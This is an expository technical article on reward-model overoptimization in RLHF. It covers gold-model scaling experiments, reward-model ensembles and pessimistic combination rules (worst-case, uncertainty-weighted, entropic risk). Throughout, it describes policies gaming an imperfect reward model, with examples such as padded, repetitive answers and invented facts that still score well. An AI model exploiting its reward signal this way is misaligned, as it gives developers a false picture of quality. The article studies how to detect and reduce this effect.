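# Uncertainty-penalized, constrained and bounded RLHF objectives against reward-model exploitation

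## How the gold-reward peak is measured

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model on people's judgments of its responses. People compare pairs of responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to score any response. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. The practical reason for this indirect approach is that people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

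The reward model only approximates what people want, so its score is a proxy for quality. Training that raises the proxy reward also raises quality at first, but past some point quality falls while the proxy reward keeps climbing. Researchers call this overoptimization, or reward hacking, and treat it as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Lambert's *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his online textbook, gives as examples verbose, confident-sounding answers that are no more helpful, and repeated rare tokens that raise the score because of some artifact in the reward model. The chapter distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting. An overfitted model does badly on new examples of the task it was trained on, whereas an overoptimized model gets higher reward-model scores even on new prompts, without a matching gain in quality.

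Several proposals change the training objective to delay or prevent the decline in gold reward. Some subtract a penalty where the reward estimate is uncertain, or estimate reward pessimistically where preference data are sparse. Others hold each reward at a threshold, or bound and center it. Evaluating any of them requires measuring the decline, usually with the design from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022).

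### Scores from comparisons

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. It assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the probability of a person preferring y to another response y′ depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal rewards are each preferred half the time, while a response whose reward is 2 higher than the other's is preferred 88% of the time. Developers typically build the reward model by taking a pretrained language model, replacing its output layer with one that produces a single number, and adjusting the weights to maximize the probability that the rewards assign to the recorded choices.

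The formula uses only the gaps between rewards, so the comparisons leave a constant undetermined. Adding 100 to the reward of every response to a given prompt changes no predicted preference, and the constant may differ from prompt to prompt because each comparison stays within one prompt. Liu and colleagues express this in statistical terms by saying that only reward differences are identifiable. A raw score of 3 therefore means nothing by itself. This does no harm when the score only has to rank answers to the same question, but it can matter when setting a fixed threshold on the score or comparing the raw scores of two reward models from separate training runs.

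### Two ways of optimizing a score

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which leaves the language model's weights unchanged. It draws n responses from the reference policy (the model before preference training) and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. A larger n means more optimization. To compare this with training on a common scale, researchers use the KL divergence. This is the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under the new policy to its probability under the reference policy, averaged over the new policy's responses. The unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural.

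For best-of-n the divergence has a simple formula, and the derivation is short. Rank all possible responses by proxy reward. A single draw from the reference policy lands at a uniformly random quantile u between 0 and 1, and the best of n draws lands at u with density n·u^(n−1). The divergence is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) over the winners, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That last average equals −1/n, so

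KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Best-of-n sampling reaches a KL divergence of 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and 10 nats at n = 60,000. Each further nat takes about 2.7 times as many samples, which is why best-of-n experiments stop at low KL divergences. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) went up to n = 12,500, or 8.4 nats, on 1,000 prompts. Generating and scoring the answers took roughly 700 hours on A100 GPUs.

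The derivation assumes that no two sampled responses are identical. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that the formula is in general only an upper bound. In their example, a model has two equally likely outputs, so the true divergence cannot exceed log 2 (about 0.69 nats), but the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when n² times the probability of the most likely response is far below 1. Paragraphs of free text should usually meet this condition, but one-word answers will not, so a best-of-n curve on a short-answer task can overstate how far the policy has moved.

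Reinforcement learning changes the weights instead. In PPO (proximal policy optimization), the standard algorithm in this literature, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the update makes a response more probable if it beat the estimate of a learned value function, the critic. PPO clips each update so that the policy moves only a little at a time. The more recent GRPO drops the critic and compares each response with others in a group. Either way, developers usually add a penalty for drifting from the reference policy. Coste and colleagues write the penalized reward as

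r(x, y) − β·log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)],

where π is the policy in training, π_ref the reference policy and β the KL coefficient. Averaged over the policy's responses, the penalty is β times the KL divergence. Training therefore aims to maximize expected reward minus β·KL.

This objective has an exact solution. Define

π_best(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x),

with Z(x) chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting shows that expected reward minus β·KL(π, π_ref) equals β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π, π_best). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest, at zero, when π equals π_best. So the ideal policy is the reference policy with every response reweighted by exp(r/β). Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL Penalties Is Better Viewed as Bayesian Inference*, read it as a Bayesian update in which the reference policy is the prior and the reward supplies the evidence.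 The arbitrary constant from the Bradley-Terry model drops out, because it multiplies Z(x) by the same factor as the numerator.

Errors in the reward carry over to the ideal policy. If the reward model overrates one response by 1 point, the ideal policy multiplies that response's odds against correctly scored responses by e (about 2.7) when β is 1, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that, if the proxy is right on average, the gap between proxy and gold reward depends on 1/β and on the proxy's mean squared error.

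Real training only approximates this ideal, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out for PPO and GRPO. Best-of-n also comes close. Under the conditions of *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024), it converges to the best policy available within the same KL budget. The formula is therefore a fair description of the policy that both RL and best-of-n approximate. Each method below replaces either the reward r, the KL penalty, or the point at which optimization stops.

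### The experiment with a gold model

Plotting true quality against KL divergence requires many judgments of true quality, and human labels are expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used a large reward model in place of human labelers. This gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following system. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred, and held back a tenth of the pairs for testing. On the rest they trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model at every stage. For most PPO runs they set the KL penalty to zero. They shifted each reward model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero.

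One prompt from the experiment gives the flavour. Asked "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the policy's best of 10 answers, by the score of a 12-million-parameter proxy, was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado as a swirling cloud of sharp debris. Its proxy score was 0.90 and its gold score −0.34. (At n = 30,000 the winner was a rambling definition of a pothole, which the gold model liked better than the sponge. Single prompts are noisy, and the clean curves appear only in averages.)

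Averaged over prompts, gold reward rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted the curves with d, the square root of the KL divergence, on the horizontal axis. The square root is natural because for small changes KL grows with the square of the size of the change, which makes d behave like a distance. The fits were

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

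where R is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy. (The paper writes α and β for the two coefficients; a and b leave β free for the KL coefficient.) In both, a governs the initial climb and b the force that bends the curve down.

These are empirical fits, and the evidence for them is uneven. The experimenters chose the best-of-n form using data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they later ran n up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning form cannot be right near the origin, where its slope is infinite, but they kept it because the alternatives they tried extrapolated worse or needed an extra parameter. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) later reported that the same form fits results from methods that train on preferences directly, with no separate reward model. That study used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of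 gold reward, and the form had half the error of a quadratic in KL.

### Where the peak lies and how high it is

The peak's location and height follow from setting the slope of each fit to zero. For best-of-n, the slope a − 2b·d is zero at d = a/(2b), so the peak is at a KL divergence of a²/(4b²) and has a height of a²/(4b). (A caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum gold score, but that is the value of d at the peak.) For reinforcement learning, the slope a − b − b·log d is zero at d = exp(a/b − 1), so the peak is at a KL divergence of exp(2a/b − 2) and has a height of b·exp(a/b − 1).

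Location and height can move separately, and made-up coefficients for best-of-n show how.

| a | b | KL at the peak | Height of the peak | Samples needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 6.25 | 1.25 | about 1,400 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 11.1 | 1.67 | about 180,000 |
| 0.8 | 0.15 | 7.1 | 1.07 | about 3,300 |

If the first row is the untreated reward model, a method that lowers b from 0.2 to 0.15 without changing a moves the peak later and raises it by a third, but reaching the new peak takes over a hundred times as many samples. A penalty that marks down good unusual answers along with bad ones might also lower a, say to 0.8. The peak would then still come later than in the untreated case, at 7.1 nats instead of 6.25, but it would be lower, at 1.07 instead of 1.25. A user who could have stopped the untreated run at its peak would lose about 15% of the attainable reward, even though the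 method would look like an improvement if judged only by when overoptimization sets in.

The peak is much more sensitive to b under the reinforcement-learning form, because b appears in an exponent. With a = 1, lowering b from 0.4 to 0.35 doubles the KL divergence at the peak, from 20 nats to 41, and raises its height by a quarter, from 1.79 to 2.24.

In the best-of-n experiments, a and b both changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, roughly with the logarithm of its parameter count, and b fell as the proxy grew. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found that one value of a fit every proxy size, so only b varied. By the formula above, larger proxies therefore gave later and higher peaks. The size of the policy mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at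 almost the same KL divergence.

More preference data also gave higher gold reward and less overoptimization, though the coefficients did not follow a clean law. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely beat random guessing, which gives a validation loss of 0.693. Repeating the same data helped much less than adding new data. The loss was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four passes, but 0.655 after a single pass over 8,000.

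Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose a law for the height of the peak. They model responses as independent draws from a normal distribution of gold reward, and find that the most any policy could gain from M comparisons within a KL budget K grows as the smaller of √K and √log M. They then repeated the gold-model experiment on a larger scale, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and report that the law explains 97 to 99% of the variation. They recommend letting the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Under this law, collecting more data is a weak remedy, since going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises √log M by only about 12%. Because the law describes only the most a policy could gain, it cannot show how quickly gold reward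 falls when a run continues past the peak.

### What a comparison has to report

A method proposed to reduce overoptimization should be compared with the untreated reward model on where the gold reward peaks, how high the peak is, how fast the gold reward declines afterward, and what resources are required.

The KL divergence at which gold reward peaks is only comparable between runs that use the same optimizer. In Gao's experiment, PPO used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, and in Coste and colleagues' experiments, PPO runs went as far as 150 nats while best-of-n stopped at 8.4. Even under the same optimizer, policies with the same KL divergence can behave quite differently, since a policy may drift in ways that affect neither the gold nor the proxy reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two optimizers looked much more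 alike, though PPO reached the higher peak.

The peak's height is the highest gold reward the policy can reach, and it is the most important measure for someone who can tell when to stop training. Height also helps identify methods that only slow training. If the best gold reward at each KL divergence (the frontier) is unchanged, the policy is moving along the same curve more slowly, which is how Gao's team described the effect of the KL penalty in their runs.

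The rate of decline after the peak matters to anyone who cannot tell when to stop optimizing. Under the best-of-n fit, gold reward returns to its starting value at four times the KL divergence of the peak. Under the reinforcement-learning fit, it retains 61% of its peak gain at that KL and returns to its starting value only at about 7.4 times the peak KL. A method could therefore be useful if it slowed the decline, even without moving the peak.

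These methods require extra computation, tuning and labels. An ensemble of five reward models requires training and running all five. Most methods add a coefficient, and someone has to try several values of it. The need for gold-reward queries is the easiest to overlook. In an experiment, the gold model can score any checkpoint, but outside one, each query requires a person's judgment. A method that needs gold scores to choose its settings therefore uses labels that could have helped find the peak of the untreated run.

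Many papers report only the final checkpoint, which can rank two methods in the wrong order. For example, a reinforcement-learning run with a = 1 and b = 0.4 peaks at 20 nats with a height of 1.79, while a treated run with a = 0.85 and b = 0.33 peaks at 23 nats with a height of 1.60. If both stop at 100 nats, the treated run has the higher gold reward, 0.90 to 0.79, because the curves cross at about 73 nats. The treatment therefore helps a developer who always trains for that long but hurts one who stops at the peak. A final checkpoint can also understate a slower method that has not reached its peak by the last step. Coste and colleagues plot whole curves for their main settings, but their comparisons across model sizes and amounts of data show gold reward at the end of a fixed budget, normally 12,500 samples or 3,000 PPO steps. They doubled the steps for their largest reward models because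 the policies trained against them moved more slowly.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) compares the full distributions of proxy and gold scores because mean rewards miss disagreements among the highest-scoring responses, which optimization favors. A gold model that has common origins with its proxies may also share their faults, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) note in the conference version of their paper that the synthetic setup gives only a lower bound on overoptimization.

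### Noise in the score and unfamiliar responses

Why does the curve bend at all? Gao and colleagues borrow two explanations from an existing taxonomy of Goodhart effects.

In regressional Goodhart, the proxy is the gold reward plus random noise. Picking the response with the highest score then picks partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. If both are normally distributed with mean zero, the expected gold reward of a response with score s is

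s·Var(gold)/(Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

When the variances are equal, half of every gain in proxy reward is real. The policy improves less than the proxy reward indicates, but it never gets worse, because the expression keeps rising with s. Since this kind of noise makes the gold reward rise more slowly, the experimenters attribute to it the amount by which a falls short of the proxy reward's slope.

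Extremal Goodhart occurs when the proxy fails outside the range of its training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training comparisons, the reward model learns to reward length. The policy then writes answers longer than any in the training data, where extra length no longer makes them better. This can lower gold reward without limit, and Gao's team expected it to account for most of b. They based this on their interpretation of the fits, and no experiment isolated the effect.

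*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes best-of-n under different kinds of noise when true reward has an upper limit, and finds that the outcome depends on the tail of the noise. With normally distributed noise, an enormous error is so improbable that a very high score remains good evidence of a good response, and quality keeps rising with n. With Laplace noise, whose tails are fatter, quality levels off. With heavy-tailed noise, an extreme error is hardly less likely than a large one, so an extreme score is eventually no evidence of a good response, and quality falls back to the average of the reference policy. How well the proxy correlates with true reward only affects how large n must be before this shows. If the noise is normal but largest for the worst responses, those responses supply most of the extreme scores, and best-of-n can do worse than picking at random.

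In simulations with n up to 512, the curves behaved as the theory predicts, except in some heavy-tailed cases where the downturn would have come at a larger n. Downturns were rare with real reward models. In public sets of answers to mathematics, science, coding and instruction-following prompts, Gui and colleagues found them only in code generation. That is mildly reassuring, but those sets held 32 responses per prompt, or about 2.5 nats, and they also prove that a curve rising over a finite set of samples is not guaranteed to keep rising beyond it. In a separate test with 256 answers per problem, when one reward model scored mathematics answers without the questions, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and then fell by 6 percentage points.

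A falling gold-reward curve is compatible with heavy-tailed noise, unfamiliar responses, or both, and the remedies differ. Combining several reward models reduces noise that varies between them, but not errors that they all make because none of them was trained on similar responses.

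## The case for penalizing disagreement among reward models

Five reward models trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds will agree about most ordinary responses. Each will also make some errors of its own, because the seed determines its starting weights and the order of its training data. Training a policy against one of these models tends to produce responses that the model happens to overrate. The other four would probably score those responses lower. If this diagnosis is right, the developer should score responses with all five models and give the policy less reward when they disagree.

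Averaging the scores already helps. Under the regressional Goodhart formula, half of every gain in proxy reward is real when gold reward and noise have equal variance. Averaging five scores with independent noise cuts the noise variance to a fifth, which raises the real share to 1/(1 + 1/5), or 83%. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* makes a more general argument, applying its bound on the gap between proxy and gold reward to an average over separate training runs and deriving how fast that average converges. The average converges on what the training procedure typically produces, so an error common to every run remains.

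Averaging also does not account for differences in noise between responses. Gui and colleagues found that best-of-n could do worse than random choice when the noise was largest for the worst responses. In that situation, lowering each response's score according to how uncertain it is could help.

### Three ways to combine the scores

Coste and colleagues compared three rules for turning the scores R₁, …, R_k of k reward models into one proxy reward:

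- Mean: R̄ = (R₁ + … + R_k)/k.
- Worst-case optimization (WCO): the lowest of the k scores.
- Uncertainty-weighted optimization (UWO): R̄ − λ·Var, where Var is the average squared distance of the scores from R̄, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

One member with a large enough error can raise a bad response's mean score above a good one's, so the mean is not a conservative rule. WCO overrates a response only if every member does, and it has no parameter to tune, but a single member's mistakenly low score can make it underrate a good response. UWO lets the developer choose how heavily to penalize disagreement. Both are lower confidence bounds, meaning estimates of reward minus a penalty that grows with uncertainty. With five normally distributed scores, the lowest lies on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, so WCO's penalty grows with the standard deviation, while UWO's grows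 with its square.

Here is how five members might score three responses to one prompt.

| Response | Scores from the five members | Mean | WCO | UWO, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 1.8, 2.2, 1.9, 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| B | 5, 4.5, 1, 1.5, 1 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 1.03 |
| C (a bad response) | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.00 |

Two members rate B very highly and three rate it poorly. Under the mean, B beats A by 2.6 to 2.0. WCO reverses the order. UWO also reverses it if λ is above about 0.19, because the variance of B's scores is 3.14 and that of A's is only 0.02. At λ = 0.1, B would still win, by 2.29 to 2.00.

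Every rule ranks C first. Five accurate models would each give a very good response a score of 4, but five models with the same blind spot would each give a bad response the same score. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that the scores alone cannot distinguish the two cases. If a response's true quality is raised by any amount h and every member's error is lowered by h, all the scores stay the same. Distinguishing the cases therefore requires outside evidence, such as a human judgment or an exact check of the answer, or a further assumption about the errors.

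Disagreement among reward models reflects only the errors they don't share. Suppose each model's error is the sum of a shared part c and an independent part u. With five models, the error of the mean has variance Var(c) + Var(u)/5, while the expected disagreement is four-fifths of Var(u). The shared part carries over in full to the mean without adding to the disagreement. The value of penalizing disagreement therefore depends on how much of the error in real reward models is independent, and Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that much of the error is shared.

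Unlike the mean, WCO and UWO also need the members to share a zero point, which preference data do not supply. If the fifth member scored every response to this prompt 5 points lower, WCO would return that member's score regardless of the other four. The ranking under the mean would not change. Afrin and Shihab put their judges on a common scale by subtracting an offset and dividing by a scale factor, both set on separate calibration data. They note that this does not remove offsets that vary from prompt to prompt.

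### The experiment of Coste and colleagues

Coste and colleagues ran what they describe as the first study of ensembles as a remedy for overoptimization in language models. They followed the gold-model design, using openly available components. The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. The proxy reward models, also built from Pythia, had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. The gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model that the AlpacaFarm project had trained on human preferences.

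The experimenters first fine-tuned the policy and the proxies on 10,000 demonstrations of instruction following. The fine-tuned model then wrote two responses to each of 46,000 instructions, and the gold model marked the better one. Because human annotators often disagree on a quarter or more of comparisons, the experimenters also made a second version of the data with 25% of the labels flipped. After five passes over the data, each proxy correctly predicted between 60% and 75% of held-out preferences.

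An ensemble normally had five reward models, all trained on the same data with the same settings. They differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the examples. Training each model on a different subset of the data would have made them more diverse, but the experimenters expected less data to make each one worse. For comparison, they optimized against each of the five models alone and averaged the results. Best-of-n used up to 12,500 samples, and PPO ran for 3,000 steps.

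With best-of-n and the 44-million-parameter proxies, neither WCO nor UWO showed any overoptimization, with or without label noise. The mean did overoptimize when the labels were noisy. All three rules finished above the average single model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. (The abstract of Coste and colleagues gives the improvement as "up to 70%".)

Those percentages should be read with care because a reward score has no natural zero. A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 is a gain of 75%, but the same rise on a scale shifted by 1, from 1.4 to 1.7, is a gain of 21%. Win rates avoid this problem, and Coste and colleagues also counted how often the gold model scored the ensemble-trained policy's answer above the answer of a policy trained on a single member.

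| Setting | Mean | WCO | UWO, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, 44M proxies, clean labels | 54.9% | 57.1% | 57.2% |
| Best-of-n, 44M proxies, noisy labels | 57.8% | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| Best-of-n, 7M proxies, noisy labels | 57.7% | 58.8% | 61.3% |
| Best-of-n, 1.3B proxies, noisy labels | 72.3% | 71.2% | 73.8% |
| PPO, 44M proxies, clean labels | 58.1% | 59.4% | 60.2% |
| PPO, 44M proxies, noisy labels | 60.2% | 62.2% | 63.0% |
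| PPO, 7M proxies, noisy labels | 50.8% | 57.9% | 59.0% |
| PPO, 1.3B proxies, noisy labels | 56.2% | 62.9% | 63.1% |

The standard deviations across the five single-model opponents are about 1 point for best-of-n and 3 to 4 points for PPO. Under best-of-n, most of the advantage over a single model comes from using five models, whichever rule combines their scores. In the noisy 44-million-parameter case, the three rules' win rates are within a point of each other, even though the mean overoptimized and WCO and UWO did not. The penalty seems to add more under PPO. With the smallest proxies, averaging barely beat a single model under PPO, while WCO and UWO won 58 to 59% of comparisons. That would fit the diagnosis, since PPO pushes the policy further and has more opportunity to find one member's mistakes.

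PPO was also harder to control. Without a KL penalty, WCO and UWO reduced overoptimization and ended with higher gold reward than the alternatives, but it still declined. Adding a KL coefficient of 0.01 stopped the decline with no noticeable loss of reward. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, and its final gold reward was considerably lower as a result. At every coefficient tested, WCO and UWO matched or exceeded the average single model's final gold reward.

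The main PPO plots use the coefficient that gave each method its best final gold reward. With noisy labels, this was 0.1 for the mean and 0.01 for the other methods, including the single models. A single model therefore reached a higher final gold reward with a coefficient that allowed some overoptimization than with the one that prevented it. Choosing coefficients this way also requires gold scores.

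### Peak reward and final reward

All the gains above compare gold reward at the end of a run, and comparing peaks could give quite different results. For example, if a single model's gold reward peaked at 1.25 and fell to 1.0 by the end of the run, an ensemble that finished at 1.75 would beat it by 75%, but by only 40% if the single model's run is stopped at its peak.

For best-of-n, the reported curves give a partial answer. WCO and UWO never declined, so their final reward was their highest within the budget, and any peak lies beyond 8.4 nats. It is less clear how far the single models had fallen from their peaks. In an appendix, the experimenters report that overoptimization was hard to observe with best-of-n unless they added label noise. With clean labels, the average single-model curve had therefore probably not fallen far by 12,500 samples, and most of the 30% should be a real gain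 in attainable reward. Since all methods have the same KL divergence at the same n, it is also a gain on the frontier. With noisy labels, the single models did decline, so part of the 75% reflects a loss that early stopping would have avoided.

The PPO results are harder to interpret because the policies did not all move the same distance from the initial policy, and the measured distances are approximate. To get a less noisy estimate, Coste and colleagues measured KL divergence as half the average squared log-ratio between the new and old probabilities of a response. This agrees with the true divergence only while the two policies are close. By the formula as printed, a policy that made each of its responses e¹⁰ times more probable than before would have a measured divergence of 50 nats, but a true divergence of 10. Their PPO plots can show which run moved further from the initial policy,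 but a peak at 100 on their scale is not comparable to a peak at 100 nats in another study.

They also extended some PPO runs to 10,000 steps, with noisy labels and a KL coefficient of 0.01. The ensembles' gold reward stayed level, and the paper concludes that ensembling "removes the need for early stopping", which goes beyond the evidence. Any positive KL coefficient gives the objective a fixed best policy, and a policy that has nearly reached it will hardly change however long training continues. The runs with no KL penalty are a harder test, and in those both WCO and UWO overoptimized within 3,000 steps.

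### How much the settings matter

UWO requires choosing a coefficient, λ. Coste and colleagues found λ = 0.5 best for best-of-n, but most reasonable values gave similar final rewards, and they suggest that tuning may be unnecessary. Ensembles of four reward models did noticeably better than ensembles of three, while a fifth model usually added little. The ensembles kept their advantage over single models when the researchers raised the share of flipped labels to 35%.

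In these experiments, the benefits of using an ensemble added to those of a larger reward model or more data. With the training set fixed at 46,000 examples, larger proxies gave higher final gold reward under every rule, and WCO and UWO still outperformed single models when the proxy was about as large as the policy. The same held when the experimenters varied the amount of data and kept the proxy at 44 million parameters. They argue that an ensemble also takes fewer resources than a larger reward model, because it only requires fine-tuning an existing pretrained model several times, whereas a larger reward model requires a larger pretrained model to start from.

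Keeping only the best of five reward models requires a way to identify it, and validation loss, the usual test, did not provide one. Among the members trained on clean labels, the member with the highest validation loss was the one that did not overoptimize, while others with lower losses did. This strengthens the case for using all five.

The most direct evidence for the diagnosis comes from tracking disagreement during PPO. When the policy was trained on the mean, the variance among ensemble members grew almost threefold with clean labels and about 2.5-fold with noisy ones, as the policy moved toward responses like B. With UWO at λ = 0.1 and noisy labels, the variance grew by only about 20%. This second result is weaker evidence because UWO penalizes variance directly, which would limit disagreement somewhat even if disagreement had nothing to do with quality. The mean carries no such penalty,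 although disagreement could also have risen under it simply because the policy was producing less familiar text.

Sample answers suggest which errors the ensembles catch. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the policy trained by PPO on a single reward model named the right airport, then repeated that it was a major hub for a variety of airlines until it ran out of space. The policies trained with WCO and UWO wrote shorter and more varied answers, but they put the same airport about 43 and 70 miles away, respectively. The best-of-n winners under the three rules gave 10.7, 17.6 and 23.7 miles. At most one of these five distances can be right. Reward models this small presumably could not check a distance, so, as with response C, an invented figure would not lower the score from any member.

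Later experiments suggest that the method needs favorable conditions. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) used the same AlpacaFarm data with 25% label noise and found that an ensemble did not prevent overoptimization unless each member had trained for at least three passes over the data; one pass was not enough. This is possibly because members that share a pretrained model and training data need that long to diverge. If so, an ensemble could fail because its members agree too much, and a developer monitoring their variance would see no sign of the problem.

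*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) ran WCO on AlpacaFarm as a baseline for a rival method, with a gold model built on Llama 3 8B. WCO overoptimized earlier there than on a larger dataset, which had produced a more accurate proxy. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used as its reward the average judgment of four language models from different developers, including the model being trained. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems rose at first, then fell with longer training while the average judgment kept rising. The four models were much more varied than five seeds of one reward model, but the experiment tested only averaging. It is therefore evidence against using the mean, but does not show whether a penalty for disagreement would have helped.

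### One formula for all three rules

The choice between the mean, WCO and UWO looks arbitrary so far. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives all three from one expression. The paper is purely theoretical.

They replace the single score of a response with a probability distribution p over its possible rewards. For an ensemble of five, p gives each member's score a probability of one fifth. Now suppose an adversary may replace p with another distribution Q in order to make the expected reward as low as possible, but has to pay β times the KL divergence of Q from p. The effective reward is the lowest total that the adversary can reach, the minimum over Q of

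E_Q[r] + β·KL(Q, p).

The solution uses the same algebra as the ideal policy under a KL penalty. Define Q*(r) = p(r)·exp(−r/β)/Z, with Z = E_p[exp(−r/β)] so that the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting shows that the adversary's total equals β·KL(Q, Q*) − β·log Z. The first term is smallest, at zero, when Q equals Q*, so

effective reward = −β·log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

This quantity is called the entropic risk measure. *Entropic Risk Constrained Soft-Robust Policy Optimization* (2020) had already applied it in reinforcement learning to protect a policy against errors in a model of its environment.

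For response B with β = 1, the adversary puts about 38% of the probability on each of the two 1s and 23% on the 1.5, leaving under 2% for the 4.5 and the 5 together. This lowers the expected reward from 2.6 to 1.18. Adding the KL penalty of 0.45 gives an effective reward of 1.63. The members hardly differ on response A, so the adversary can lower its reward only slightly, and the effective reward is 1.99. A therefore scores higher than B, as it does under WCO and UWO.

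When β is very large, the penalty for changing the probabilities keeps the adversary from changing them, and the formula gives the mean. As β approaches zero, the penalty disappears, the adversary puts all the probability on the lowest score, and the formula gives WCO. The effective reward is never below the lowest member's score, because no reweighting of the scores has a lower average. With k members, it exceeds that score by at most β·log k.

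UWO comes from assuming that p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The expectation of exp(−r/β) is then exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), and taking −β times the logarithm leaves

μ − σ²/(2β).

This is UWO with λ = 1/(2β). The table compares it with the exact formula for the example.

| β | Equivalent λ | A, exact | B, exact | B, normal approximation (UWO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 2.00 | 2.45 | 2.44 |
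| 1 | 0.5 | 1.99 | 1.63 | 1.03 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.98 | 1.37 | −0.54 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 1.92 | 1.09 | −13.1 |

The approximation is excellent when pessimism is weak, but it soon breaks down as pessimism grows. At λ = 1, UWO gives B a reward of −0.54, although no member scored it below 1. Hahami and colleagues note that no distribution over the members' scores could justify such a value. B's reward falls below every member's score once λ exceeds 0.51. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) used λ = 1 for its UWO baseline, so the setting is plausible, but whether the problem arises in practice depends on how widely the scores spread.

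The variance also doesn't distinguish unusually low scores from unusually high ones. Reflecting B's scores around their mean gives 0.2, 0.7, 4.2, 3.7 and 4.2, so most members now score the response high and two score it very low. UWO with λ = 0.5 still gives 1.03, while the exact formula with β = 1 gives 1.29 instead of 1.63 because very low scores count for more than very high ones. UWO can also fall when a member raises its score. Raising the first member's original score for B from 5 to 6 would lower UWO from 1.03 to 0.67, since at λ = 0.5 any increase in a score already more than 1 point above the mean adds more to the penalty than to the average.

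Hahami and colleagues suggest setting λ to 1/(2β), where β is the KL coefficient already in the training objective, so that nobody has to tune it. This could make the penalty far too large. With the KL coefficient of 0.01 that Coste and colleagues used, λ would be 50, a hundred times the value that worked best for them in best-of-n. Even response A, on which the members nearly agree, would then receive 1.0, well below its lowest score of 1.8. The exact formula would stay within 0.016 of the lowest member's score and so would be almost the same as WCO. The suggestion also makes how far to distrust the reward depend on how far the policy may move, though the two have no necessary connection. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge this and allow separate coefficients, but the adversary's coefficient then becomes a free parameter again.

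Hahami and colleagues also derive an optimistic counterpart. Instead of imagining an adversary, they average over the uncertainty in the Bayesian reading of RLHF, which gives +β·log E_p[exp(r/β)]. This is never below the mean, so it adds a bonus for uncertainty. With β = 1, response B would score 3.91 and easily beat A. Uncertainty alone is therefore not a reason for pessimism. The reason has to come from the diagnosis that a policy searching for high scores will land on overrated responses more often than on underrated ones.

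All of these rules need an estimate of how uncertain a score is, and five members give a poor one. For normally distributed scores, the relative error of a variance estimated from k members is √(2/(k − 1)), which is 71% for five. Ten members would reduce it to 47%, and getting it down to 10% would take about 200. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the normal approximation as the default for small ensembles, because they argue that skewness and higher terms are even harder to estimate and that the exact formula reacts strongly to a single low score when β is small. They estimate the variance by dividing by k − 1 instead of k, which makes it 3.93 for B. With β = 1, their default then gives B a score of 0.64, again below every member's score.

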